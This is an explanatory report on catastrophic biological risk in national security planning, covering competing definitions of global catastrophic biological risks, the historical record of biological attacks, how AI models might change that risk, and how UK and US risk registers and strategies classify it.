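# Catastrophic biological risk in national security planning and how it is monitored as AI advances

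## Biological risk and what AI could change

Biological risk is the possibility that a living organism, or a toxin it produces, will harm people, animals or crops. Most of it is ordinary infectious disease, which doctors and public health agencies deal with every day. Governments treat a small part of it as a national security matter because an epidemic can kill as many people as a war, and because people have occasionally tried to spread disease on purpose. Since 2023, governments have also asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes the worst events more likely.

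American policy addresses biological threats from nature, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks together. The 2018 national biodefence strategy refers to threats "naturally occurring, accidental, or deliberate in origin". *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the phrase with approval.

Nature is by far the largest source of biological risk. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, puts reported COVID-19 deaths at 7 million or more and cites an International Monetary Fund estimate of about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. HIV, Ebola and SARS all reached humans from animals, as most emerging diseases do. As farms and towns spread into wild land, people come closer to the animals that carry these diseases.

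Accidents have done less damage, but they recur. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people in the surrounding city. In 2004 two researchers were exposed to the SARS virus at a Beijing institute, which set off an outbreak. In 2014 safety lapses at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax.

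Specialists distinguish between preventing accidents (biosafety) and preventing attacks (biosecurity). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosafety" to refer to accidental exposure or release in legitimate research. Biosecurity concerns people who make, obtain or release harmful agents deliberately or without authorisation. Real events do not always fit clearly into one category. Sverdlovsk was an accident, but at a military site, and scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 began with an infected animal or a research incident.

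### Hazard, threat, vulnerability and risk

Officials also distinguish between hazard, threat, vulnerability and risk, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) defines a hazard as any natural or man-made source or cause of harm. A virus circulating in bats is a hazard. A threat, unlike a hazard, is aimed at something, as when a group intends to spread disease and has the means to do it. Under the DHS definition, someone with the intent but not the capability is an adversary but not yet a threat. However, the short definition that FEMA, the US emergency management agency, takes from the same lexicon also counts natural occurrences as threats. A vulnerability is a feature that leaves a target open to harm, such as a population's lack of immunity or a hospital's lack of spare beds. Risk combines the likelihood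 of harm with its consequences.

For deliberate attacks DHS splits the likelihood into two numbers, the chance that someone attacks and the chance that an attack succeeds once someone tries. Multiply those by the harm and the product is a simple measure of risk:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does

In the lexicon's worked example, an attack has a 5% chance of being attempted and must get past two defences, which fail 10% and 30% of the time. The chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.15%. If a new technology doubled both the chance of an attempt and the combined chance of getting past both defences, the result would be 0.6%, four times as high. AI could in principle change any of these probabilities, which is one reason people who agree about a given AI system can still disagree about the risk.

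DHS acknowledges that the formula has limits. Unlike storms, attackers adapt to defences and make choices, so the chance of an attack can depend on how much damage it would do. DHS also warns that past frequencies generally cannot give a precise probability for new or very rare events, such as a catastrophic terrorist attack.

### The record of deliberate use

States ran the largest biological weapons programmes. Germany infected Allied horses and mules in the First World War, and Japan's Unit 731 experimented on prisoners in the Second World War. The Soviet Union weaponised smallpox on an industrial scale under its Biopreparat programme, which came to light only in the 1990s. According to CSIS, the American wartime programme employed about 4,500 people and the Japanese one roughly 3,000.

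Yet states have seldom used the biological weapons they built. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that the United States kept the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might harm friendly troops, and that Iraq never deployed its own, probably because it doubted their effectiveness and feared retaliation. The United States renounced biological weapons development in 1969, though Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that other countries have kept programmes going. They describe the general pattern as a negative correlation between capability and motivation, meaning that the actors most able to use biological weapons have mostly had reasons not to.

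Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, had abundant motivation but not enough capability. It made the most extensive known attempt at a biological attack by anyone other than a state. Aum was a Japanese cult whose leader came to believe that his followers should hasten the apocalypse. It had around 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts repeated attempts to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo between 1990 and 1993. Apparently, none of them hurt anyone. The cult turned to chemical weapons, and in 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway.

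The best-known fatal biological attack came in 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to American media offices and to Congress. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Although the death toll was small, the clean-up cost billions of dollars. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the federal biodefence budget grew nearly elevenfold over the following years.

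Terrorist attacks with biological weapons are rare. The public Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 events between 1970 and 2019. *Going Viral*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, counts 38 among them that involved biological weapons, or 0.02%. The article also cites a database devoted to unconventional weapons, which held 107 biological incidents at its last update in 2017. Tin and colleagues used a third database and found 123 between 1990 and 2020.

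Much of the gap comes from what each database counts. The one Tin and colleagues used includes plots and threats as well as completed attacks, and it records the agent the perpetrator wanted rather than the one obtained. It also includes toxins, and the plant toxin ricin accounts for 51 of the 123 events. A figure for "biological attacks" quoted without its definition can be off by a factor of three. Even on this broad count, biological agents caused only 19 deaths in 31 years, compared with 965 from chemical agents.

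*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* collects estimates of 0.35 to 3.5 biological crimes and attacks a year, many of them hoaxes or threats that hurt nobody. *Going Viral* finds no evidence of any successful mass-casualty terrorist attack with a contagious agent.

These numbers are a fair guide to small attacks, which have happened often enough to count, but a much weaker guide to catastrophic ones. A long run without a catastrophic attack shows that such attacks have been rare under past conditions, which included the obstacles that defeated Aum. If those obstacles shrink, the old frequency no longer applies, and analysts could not tell from the databases how much it had changed.

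### Why attempts have failed

Nearly every account mentions practical skill. Much of what a laboratory worker knows is tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully written down. The man who ran Aum's biological programme had done doctoral work in virology but, on Bleek's account, had little feel for the organisms he was trying to grow. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), the fullest study of the case, drew on interviews with members of the cult, some of them on death row. At the study's launch, Danzig said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes hands-on experience (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

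Organisation also mattered, because large technical projects need many people to share what they know, and secrecy makes that harder. Sandbrink lists the difficulty of running big teams in secret among the obstacles that held back even the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. Aum's leaders were hasty and had short attention spans, so they started projects on a whim and left technical obstacles unsolved.

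Fear of detection can make materials harder to get, because ordering them is the safest way for a researcher to obtain them, and orders leave records. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers because it expected the police to trace a purchase. When the police arrested three of its leaders over a land deal in 1990, the cult took this for the start of a raid and dismantled its facilities. The police did much less than Aum feared. They took samples after neighbours complained of a foul smell from a cult building, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack.

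Bleek calls Aum's failure overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had cleared any one hurdle, others would probably have stopped it. This suggests that AI could remove one obstacle without making an attack likely. The reassurance is limited, however, because Bleek also thinks that many of the cult's troubles came from bungling and that a later group may be less inept, and because Aum is a single and very odd case.

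Few groups have wanted to cause a biological catastrophe, either. Most terrorist groups have supporters they do not want to infect, and *Going Viral* argues that COVID-19 probably put more groups off biological weapons than it attracted, because it showed how indiscriminately a contagious disease spreads. The exceptions are apocalyptic cults and others who want destruction for its own sake.

### Language models and biological design tools

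Two kinds of AI system are relevant to biological risk. A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from vast amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as gene or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. Sandbrink coined the term "biological design tool" and drew a distinction that later policy papers have adopted. Language models may let more people do what only experts could do before, while design tools may increase what experts can achieve.

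He sets out the combinations of language models and design tools in a grid. With neither, only a small number of actors can cause large-scale harm. Language models alone would give more people access to existing capabilities, while design tools alone would give greater capabilities to the same small number of actors. He worries most about the combination of both, which would give more people access to greater capabilities.

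The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 specialists in Washington. They described the danger in similar terms, as diffusion and amplification, but disagreed about how fast either would come. Some expected AI to shorten the cycle of trial and error. Others replied that tacit knowledge, patchy data and the variability of experiments still slow progress in biology.

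AI could help with some of the obstacles that made past attempts fail more than with others. Sandbrink breaks tacit knowledge into parts, and a good AI assistant might supply two of them: small adjustments that people could put into words but rarely do, and knowledge scattered across several specialities. A chatbot does little to replace muscle memory, although laboratory robots eventually might. AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision could reduce the number of people a project needs, which would make it easier to keep secret. Somebody would still have to obtain the equipment and materials. If AI makes an attack look easier, more people may try, which would raise the first term of the formula even if AI gave them no technical help and the second term stayed the same.

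Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative in 2023. Reviewing the evidence three years later, Chan and colleagues find that the added help from AI, which researchers call uplift, is real but occurs mainly in digital tasks, and that hands-on work remains a substantial barrier. They know of no published study in which an AI system designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. They think the difference AI makes depends on the user's expertise, intent and access to laboratories. A lone amateur may gain a lot of information and still be unable to act on it, while a state programme gains proportionally less but has the staff and equipment to use it.

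Language models and biological design tools have also begun to overlap. Sandbrink expected that language models tuned on biological data might one day be the strongest design tools, and Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude, a general-purpose model, designed new proteins by itself that worked in laboratory tests. The distinction still matters for monitoring because a small number of companies build the leading language models, while design tools come from universities as well as companies, often with code that is free to download. One inventory that Chan and colleagues cite found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, so observers who followed only the big AI companies would miss most of them.

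### The benefits

The same systems are already useful in medicine. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used models trained on protein sequences to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. CSIS reports that Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from a wide range of species, is about 90% accurate at distinguishing harmless from possibly harmful mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer. Language models have more basic uses, such as helping an inexperienced researcher repeat a published experiment.

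AI could also improve biodefence. The US Defense Department has a project to use AI to spot and characterise biological threats earlier, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a national monitoring system that relies on AI to analyse genetic data from wastewater and clinics. BioWatch, an earlier American programme of air sensors in cities, is a reason for some caution, because it raised so many false alarms over naturally occurring microbes that officials lost trust in it.

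Restricting these tools therefore has drawbacks, including for defence. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues even argue that in biology the infrastructure for innovation is the infrastructure for security. That seems right for vaccines and surveillance, but less obviously so for a tool whose main effect is to widen access to dangerous knowledge. Whether restricting such a tool does more good than harm depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

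A government planning for catastrophic biological risk has to answer five questions in order, because each depends on the one before. It must decide which biological events count as catastrophic, where they belong among the other dangers it prepares for, what AI adds to the risk, how anyone would know that the addition had become serious, and who would have to act on the warning.

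## What makes a biological risk catastrophic

Specialists call the worst biological events global catastrophic biological risks, or GCBRs. They agree that the term covers events far worse than an ordinary epidemic, but disagree about how bad an event must be and how to measure that. COVID-19 arguably met one definition in 2020 but fell short of others by a factor of a hundred.

### The competing definitions

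Most discussions start from a working definition that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security announced in *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* (2017). It covers events in which a biological agent could cause a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that is "beyond the collective capability" of the world's governments and private sector to control. Left unchecked, the event would cause great suffering and many deaths, and do "sustained damage" to governments, international relations, economies, social stability or global security. The agent may come from nature, a deliberate release or a laboratory escape. The definition does not specify a number of deaths. The centre's examples range from future influenza pandemics to threats to the food supply.

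Palmer, Tiu and colleagues at Stanford replied in the same issue of *Health Security* with *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. They agreed with the centre that deaths should not be the only measure of harm, and doubted that they were the best one. A disease that disabled people for years could do more damage than one that killed them, because its victims could not work and would need expensive care. The group also disputed the word "sudden", because several small outbreaks, or an outbreak combined with a cyber attack, could add up to a catastrophe even if no single event would qualify. Finally, the centre had not settled which past events met its definition. Some scholars think epidemics are the only global catastrophes in history, while others think no epidemic has qualified.

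Other definitions leave out the capacity to respond and are based on the damage to civilisation. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, define GCBRs as biological events that could severely damage human civilisation and might put its long-term survival in doubt. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) also used a definition of this type in a report on how to communicate about GCBRs, describing a development that could harm the human species as a whole "or radically change the course of human civilization". Radically changing the course of civilisation is a much stricter criterion than the 2017 definition, but harm to the species as a whole, read literally, would include COVID-19.

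The American Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in the U.S. Code's title on *Domestic Security* (2022), also refers to civilisation. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats" is looser. These may cause significant harm to civilisation or the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", and the wording does not require the infrastructure failure to be worldwide. The first example listed is severe global pandemics. A separate definition covers disasters within a single area, which may qualify if they could quickly exhaust the resources of state and local government and the private sector there.

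AI developers have set levels of harm for a narrower purpose, to decide which dangers from their models need special safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The previous version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same economic threshold for "catastrophic risk", but referred only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

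Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set a much higher threshold than OpenAI's. In the wording given by *CB Threat Models*, a third-party account of the company's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic's more demanding threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, concerned weapons whose harms could go "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". The threshold is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and was revised on 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records the new clause as referring to weapons "with potential for catastrophic harm". Taken alone, that phrase sets no minimum level of harm. Under the older wording, Anthropic's minimum was more than a thousand times OpenAI's, so two developers could both report on "catastrophic"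 biological risk and mean very different events.

### Three different tests

These definitions combine three tests: a fixed threshold for deaths or cost, damage relative to the capacity to respond, and lasting harm to civilisation.

A death count is the easiest measure to apply, at least once an event is over, but the threshold is hard to choose. OpenAI sets it in the thousands. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* loosely puts a global catastrophe at 100 million deaths. In 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, Gregory Lewis, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, suggested a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people today. He offered that figure only as a rough sign that an event threatens civilisation, and called his judgement highly controversial because others would set the threshold much lower or even higher.

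The capacity test depends on the defences as well as the disease. It is not enough on its own, because the world fails to control many diseases that nobody would call catastrophic. For example, Palmer and colleagues say that health authorities could not contain the 2009 influenza pandemic, partly because they delivered vaccines poorly, yet it was unexpectedly mild. The Hopkins definition excludes such cases by also requiring an "extraordinary" disaster, which brings back a test of size but without a numerical threshold.

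Lasting harm is the hardest to judge, because it requires a forecast of how societies would recover. It can also lead to a different conclusion than the death toll does. Lewis cites a worst-case model in which antibiotic-resistant infections kill 100 million people over 35 years and cut world output by 2% to 3.5%. That reaches the 100 million mark, but he does not regard it as a plausible GCBR, because people lived without antibiotics for most of history and civilisation survived. Conversely, the disabling disease that Palmer and colleagues imagine might kill few people but still weaken a population for generations.

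### Five hard cases

The table applies the tests to four kinds of event that have happened or could happen on a large scale, and to the anthrax letters, which were small but politically important. It uses a low and a high threshold for the count.

| Case | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars | 100 million deaths | Beyond the world's capacity to control | Lasting harm to civilisation |
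|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Passes | Fails | Disputed | Probably fails |
| 1918 influenza | Passes | Depends on the estimate | Passes | Probably fails |
| 2001 anthrax letters | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attack killing 20,000 in one city | Passes | Fails | Fails, unless the disease spreads | Probably fails |
| Crop disease causing famine | Passes if thousands starve | Possible | Depends on food stocks and trade | Possible |

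COVID-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths and about $13.8 trillion in lost output, far above OpenAI's floor. Reported deaths are an undercount. *For the Good of the Globe* cites a World Health Organization estimate of around 15 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) in 2020 and 2021 alone. The total is still well short of 100 million.

Whether COVID-19 was beyond the world's capability to control depends on what "capability" means, and the Hopkins wording allows two readings. The virus reached almost everywhere despite enormous efforts to stop it. But *For the Good of the Globe* attributes some of the harm to poor coordination between countries, so governments might have done much better with the means they had. COVID-19 is therefore a doubtful case if capability means what governments could achieve at their best, but it has a strong claim to be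 a GCBR if capability means what they can realistically be expected to achieve.

Writers who use the civilisation test generally don't count COVID-19 as a GCBR. Yassif and colleagues call it a warning shot. *Bigger than COVID-19*, from the GHS Index, which scores countries on their health security, reserves the term for outcomes "orders of magnitude greater". Two orders of magnitude above COVID-19's 7 million deaths is 700 million, close to Lewis's tenth of humanity.

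Simonsen and Viboud (2017), in *Pandemics, Severity, and Context*, call the 1918 influenza the most recent global event to meet the Hopkins definition, though they wrote before COVID-19. It killed about 6% of young adults but spared the elderly entirely in many places. Whether the death toll passes 100 million depends on the estimate and the adjustment for population. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives a toll of more than 50 million in a world of about 1.8 billion people. The same share of today's population would be more than 220 million. Simonsen and Viboud's equivalent for the modern population is much lower, at most 50 million. On either estimate, the pandemic killed well under a tenth of humanity, and the world's population soon resumed its growth, so it is hard to argue that it permanently set civilisation back.

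The anthrax letters of 2001 were not catastrophic by any of these tests. They killed five people and caused economic damage far below OpenAI's floor. Federal biodefence spending still surged afterwards, so the size of the political reaction is a poor guide to the size of the event. Palmer and colleagues warn that fear of a catastrophe can lead governments to reorganise around less important risks and leave them exposed to worse ones for generations.

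An attack that killed 20,000 people in one city would be many times deadlier than any recorded act of biological terrorism, though it has a rough precedent in war. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites records of Japanese attacks on Chinese towns, one of which started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. An attack that killed 20,000 would easily exceed OpenAI's minimum and would probably overwhelm the city's hospitals, which could bring it under the American definition for disasters in a single area. But the rest of the country and other countries could send help, so it would probably not exceed the world's collective capacity. Simonsen and Viboud asked whether a pathogen that devastated one large city or a single country would count as a GCBR. They wanted the definition, which says "widespread" without specifying how wide, to include a measure of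 geographic spread.

The answer could also change after the first reports. The toll would have a natural limit if the disease did not pass between people, but 20,000 deaths might be only the beginning if it did. Simonsen and Viboud show that early data can mislead in both directions. The first wave of the 1918 pandemic was mild, whereas in 2009 doctors at first overestimated the share of patients who would die. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, quoted in the Hopkins announcement, thought there was a good chance that people would not at first recognise the scale of an event that went on to kill 100 million. Officials may have to respond before they know which category an event belongs to.

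A crop disease could be catastrophic without infecting people. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Next Pandemic Could Attack Our Crops* describes how plant disease cuts the food and income of farming families, and how scarcity and high prices can then lead to unrest and migration. The 2017 Hopkins definition can cover such a disease, since the only cause it requires is a biological agent, and the centre lists threats to food supplies. But the word "sudden" may exclude a crop that fails over several seasons, which is a practical reason to accept Palmer and colleagues' objection to it. Some later descriptions are narrower. *No Place to Hide*, a study of how regions would withstand global catastrophes, describes GCBR scenarios as widespread infectious disease with mass casualties, and treats famine as a possible secondary effect.

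The number of people who starved would depend heavily on food stocks, trade and relief. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* defines a catastrophic food failure as one in which shortages overwhelm the capacity of governments and private companies to respond. A harvest failure that would be costly but manageable in a year of full granaries could therefore be catastrophic in a year when exporting countries had stopped exporting food.

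### The argument for a separate category

The Hopkins centre argued in 2017 that global catastrophic biological risks should be studied separately, not just as very bad epidemics, because their consequences would be extraordinary and it may be possible to do something about them. It hoped a shared definition would help to direct money and effort. The fuller argument has three premises: the worst events account for most of the expected harm, they need different preparations, and ordinary planning neglects them.

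**The worst events dominate expected harm.** Expected harm is the size of each possible event multiplied by its probability, added up over all events. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes an estimate from earlier research on terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons, in which an attack ten times as deadly is only about three times less likely. As a formula, for an attack that kills anyone at all:

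chance that an attack kills more than N people = 1 / √N

Each tenfold increase in an attack's death toll adds about three times as much expected harm as the previous one. If this pattern held up to the largest death tolls, most of the expected deaths would come from attacks deadlier than any that have happened.

The weakness of this estimate is its assumption that the curve continues far beyond the data. If no attack could kill more than 10,000 people, the formula gives an average of about 200 deaths per attack. If the limit is 5 billion, the average is about 140,000, and almost all of that comes from the extrapolated part of the curve. The formula also ignores biology. A pathogen might have to be less deadly to spread well, and it would still have to reach remote populations and get past medical countermeasures. The article acknowledges such obstacles, calls its models highly uncertain and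 recommends them only for comparing orders of magnitude. The small number of deaths from biological terrorism so far gives the formula little direct support, but does not refute it, because a pattern of this kind produces long quiet periods between rare disasters.

Natural disease provides better evidence, but that evidence is mixed. Pandemics such as those of 1918 and 2020 did far more damage than the many other outbreaks of their time. However, smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many people in the 20th century as the 1918 influenza did. It was a familiar disease that killed people year after year, so a policy limited to sudden catastrophes would not have covered it.

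Part of the disagreement is moral. *Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) emphasizes consequences across generations, because extinction or a permanent collapse would also mean the loss of everyone who might have lived later. If those lives count in full, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs most other biological risks. People who give them little weight can still worry about a pandemic that kills 100 million people, but they have much less reason to focus on the difference between that and a worse one.

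**The worst events need different preparations.** After a local disaster, unaffected places can send doctors, medicine and food. In a global one, every country needs the same things at once. *No Place to Hide* describes health systems collapsing, supply chains breaking down and essential workers disappearing from several critical sectors. A government preparing for this would need plans to keep water, power and food supplies running with a much smaller workforce, which hospital planning for a normal epidemic does not cover. Funders have also sought specialised defences. Jaime Yassif, then at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the Hopkins work, wrote in 2017 that the organisation was particularly interested in tools against novel pathogens, especially engineered ones.

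Critics can reply that most of the useful preparations, such as early detection, vaccines and well-run hospitals, are the same for large and small events. Palmer and colleagues argue that weak public health systems could allow an otherwise manageable outbreak to grow into a GCBR. If so, repairing those systems would help prevent catastrophe. Barbeschi, in *A Global Catastrophic Biological Risk Is Not Just About Biology*, likewise locates the danger in how biology and society interact. The objection is strong for surveillance and basic health care, but weaker for continuity of essential services or defences against a pathogen unlike anything doctors have seen, because everyday outbreaks give governments little reason to pay for either.

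**Ordinary planning neglects them.** Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Lewis estimated that the world spent billions of dollars a year on work related to these risks. He thought much of that money was not well targeted at the worst events, and guessed that it was worth about $1 billion after adjusting for this. Existing law had a similar gap. PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* (2026), an online guide to the 2022 Act, notes that most American emergency law concerns dangers that officials already know how to categorise, such as hurricanes and industrial accidents.

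Pandemic planners did take at least one catastrophic event seriously, though. Simonsen and Viboud point out that for decades planners modelled their severe scenarios on the 1918 influenza pandemic. Their mistake was to prepare almost entirely for influenza. In 2003 experts were watching a strain of bird flu in China when SARS, a coronavirus, spread around the world instead. That history supports planning for a wider range of pathogens, but it does not show that governments need a separate category for the most extreme outcomes. Lewis also calls his $1 billion figure a "guesstimate", and it depends on his high threshold. More of the existing spending would count if the threshold were lower.

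The most practical objection is that, under a fixed health budget, money spent preparing for a hypothetical catastrophe can't be spent on outbreaks that are nearly certain to happen. The people who lose out are mostly in poor countries, where those outbreaks kill. Lewis himself thinks disasters below his threshold deserve great resources. The conflict is less serious the more the preparations overlap. Wastewater monitoring and faster vaccine production help with both kinds of outbreak, but supporters of a stockpile that only an extreme pandemic would justify have to rely on the disputed estimates of expected harm.

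### A moving boundary

A further problem with a definition based on capacity is that the boundary moves as defences change. Cholera caused severe pandemics in 19th-century Europe. Simonsen and Viboud consider this unthinkable there now because of sanitation, though the same organism still causes epidemics in poorer places. Smallpox could become more dangerous. Vaccination wiped it out, but as of 2017 people under 50 had never received the vaccine, and the world is more crowded and mobile than before. Better general health and hygiene would counteract these risks, and Simonsen and Viboud say they do not know how bad a return of the disease would be.

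This makes it hard to track risk over time. The number of possible GCBRs could fall because there were fewer dangerous pathogens or because defences had improved, and a government that confused the two might cut the spending that had kept an event out of the category. Similarly, if AI made a dangerous pathogen easier to produce and a vaccine quicker to develop, a capacity-based measure might show no change, although the world would now depend on the vaccine arriving in time.

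Defenders of the definition can answer that planners need to know what would overwhelm their current defences. A threshold that changes with those defences is useful for this, provided that each assessment states which defences it assumes and at what date. A fixed count is better for comparing assessments from different years, or OpenAI's with Anthropic's, because it does not change when a country builds more hospitals.

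## How governments classify the risk in strategies and risk registers

Government planners categorise biological risks according to the decisions they have to make, such as which emergency plans to write, which medicines to buy and which department is responsible. They seldom have to decide whether an event would count as a GCBR. Britain puts pandemics and biological attacks on the same grid as floods, power cuts and cyber attacks. The United States uses several separate instruments: national strategies, classified estimates of terrorist risk, and a legal procedure for deciding which biological agents justify buying special medicines.

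### The British grid

A risk register is a government's ranked list of serious risks. The UK government published its latest, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It has 95 entries, eight of which are linked scenarios, according to the government's companion booklet, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

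Each entry describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of an event after officials have discarded highly unlikely extremes. Officials use it for planning, not to predict the most likely outcome. In the scenario for "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill, or about 35 million people in Britain. Health and care services face much higher demand for several years.

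Until 2023 the pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness. Officials assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for any disease that spreads through the air. Since COVID-19 they have used several scenarios to assess the impact of a risk.

In the register, likelihood is the chance that the reasonable worst case happens at least once within five years for natural hazards and accidents, or within two years for attacks. The period for attacks is shorter because malicious threats change faster. Officials sort these likelihoods into five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, with each boundary five times the one before. The top band starts at only 25% because everything on the register is fairly unlikely.

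Assessors weigh whether anyone intends to carry out an attack, whether they are capable of it, and how vulnerable the target is, then combine the three into a single percentage. For example, the UK government's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry from an older edition, says that terrorists, criminals and hostile states all remain interested in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but that terrorists in Britain are more likely to use knives, vehicles or improvised bombs.

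UK officials score impact on seven dimensions, including human welfare, economic damage and disruption to essential services, then combine the scores into one level from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives examples of each level. Level 5 covers more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties, or economic costs in the tens of billions of pounds. These bands probably still apply, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the same limit for a "moderate" risk in the 2026 edition as in 2025, up to 200 deaths.

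The table shows the positions of the main biological entries on the 2026 grid, except for the laboratory release, whose position comes from the 2025 edition.

| Entry | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Catastrophic | 5–25% in five years |
| Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease | Significant | 5–25% in five years |
| Larger-scale CBRN attacks | Catastrophic | 1% or less in two years |
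| Medium-scale CBRN attacks | Significant | 1–5% in two years |
| Smaller-scale CBRN attacks | Limited | 5–25% in two years |
| Accidental release from a laboratory | Limited | Below 0.2% in five years |

In 2025 a pandemic was the most likely of the catastrophic risks (BCI, *Navigating Risks in 2025*, 2025). In 2026 a failure of the water supply joined it in the same square of the risk matrix, after officials concluded that the effects on essential services would be worse than they had thought.

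In 2025 the register placed the larger CBRN attacks in the same square of the risk matrix as failure of the national electricity network, but in 2026 it places them in a lower likelihood band. According to the guide, further evidence has strengthened a number of the assessments of state and terrorist risks. The drop may therefore reflect better information, and it doesn't prove that an attack has become less likely. The register also has no separate entry for biological attacks, so an attack with a contagious virus and one with a radioactive source can contribute to the same score.

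The grid sorts biological events by cause as well as by size. A new virus that jumps from an animal to a person and spreads around the world is classed as a pandemic. If a terrorist releases the virus, the event is classed as a CBRN attack. An escape from a laboratory has its own entry, with limited impact and the lowest likelihood on the scale. Since a laboratory release could lead to a pandemic, a score so much milder than a pandemic's makes sense only if the scenario is an accident that health authorities contain.

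AI does not appear on the grid because the register covers "acute" risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The government assesses AI and engineering biology separately as "chronic" risks, which erode security or the economy over a longer period. Whenever officials update the register, the department responsible for each acute risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, affect it. The guide gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate and make easier for less skilled people. If AI made a biological attack more likely, the likelihood score for CBRN attacks should reflect that.

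Britain also has a more specialised assessment, the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which covers major health threats over the next five years. According to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, the assessment puts the chance of a pandemic of influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%, whereas the national register gives 5–25%. These figures need not conflict, because each applies to a particular scenario, and a pandemic in which half the population falls ill is less likely than a pandemic of any severity.

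### The American instruments

The American biodefence strategies set goals rather than rank risks. The 2018 National Biodefense Strategy had five goals: understanding the risks, preventing incidents, preparing for them, responding, and recovering. The 2022 strategy kept this structure and added deadlines, including a target of having a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat and enough for the whole American population within 130. These strategies specify what agencies must be able to do, but they give little help in deciding whether preparing for an attack deserves more money than preparing for a pandemic.

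The 2025 National Security Strategy treats biology partly as a field of economic and technological competition, naming biotechnology, AI and quantum computing as areas where American technology and standards should lead the world. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, draws on the same strategy in its annual threat assessment. It says that a powerful military, a nuclear deterrent and two oceans make some threats to the American homeland less acute. Those advantages help against invasion but much less against a contagious disease, which can arrive with an airline passenger.

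The United States has also tried an approach closer to the British grid. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced a Strategic National Risk Assessment that covered five kinds of CBRN event. DHS took its estimates of likelihood, deaths, illness and economic loss for these events from a separate assessment of terrorist risk, and kept them classified. It chose to group chemical and biological attacks on the food supply as a single, separate event, so the category of a biological attack depended on its target.

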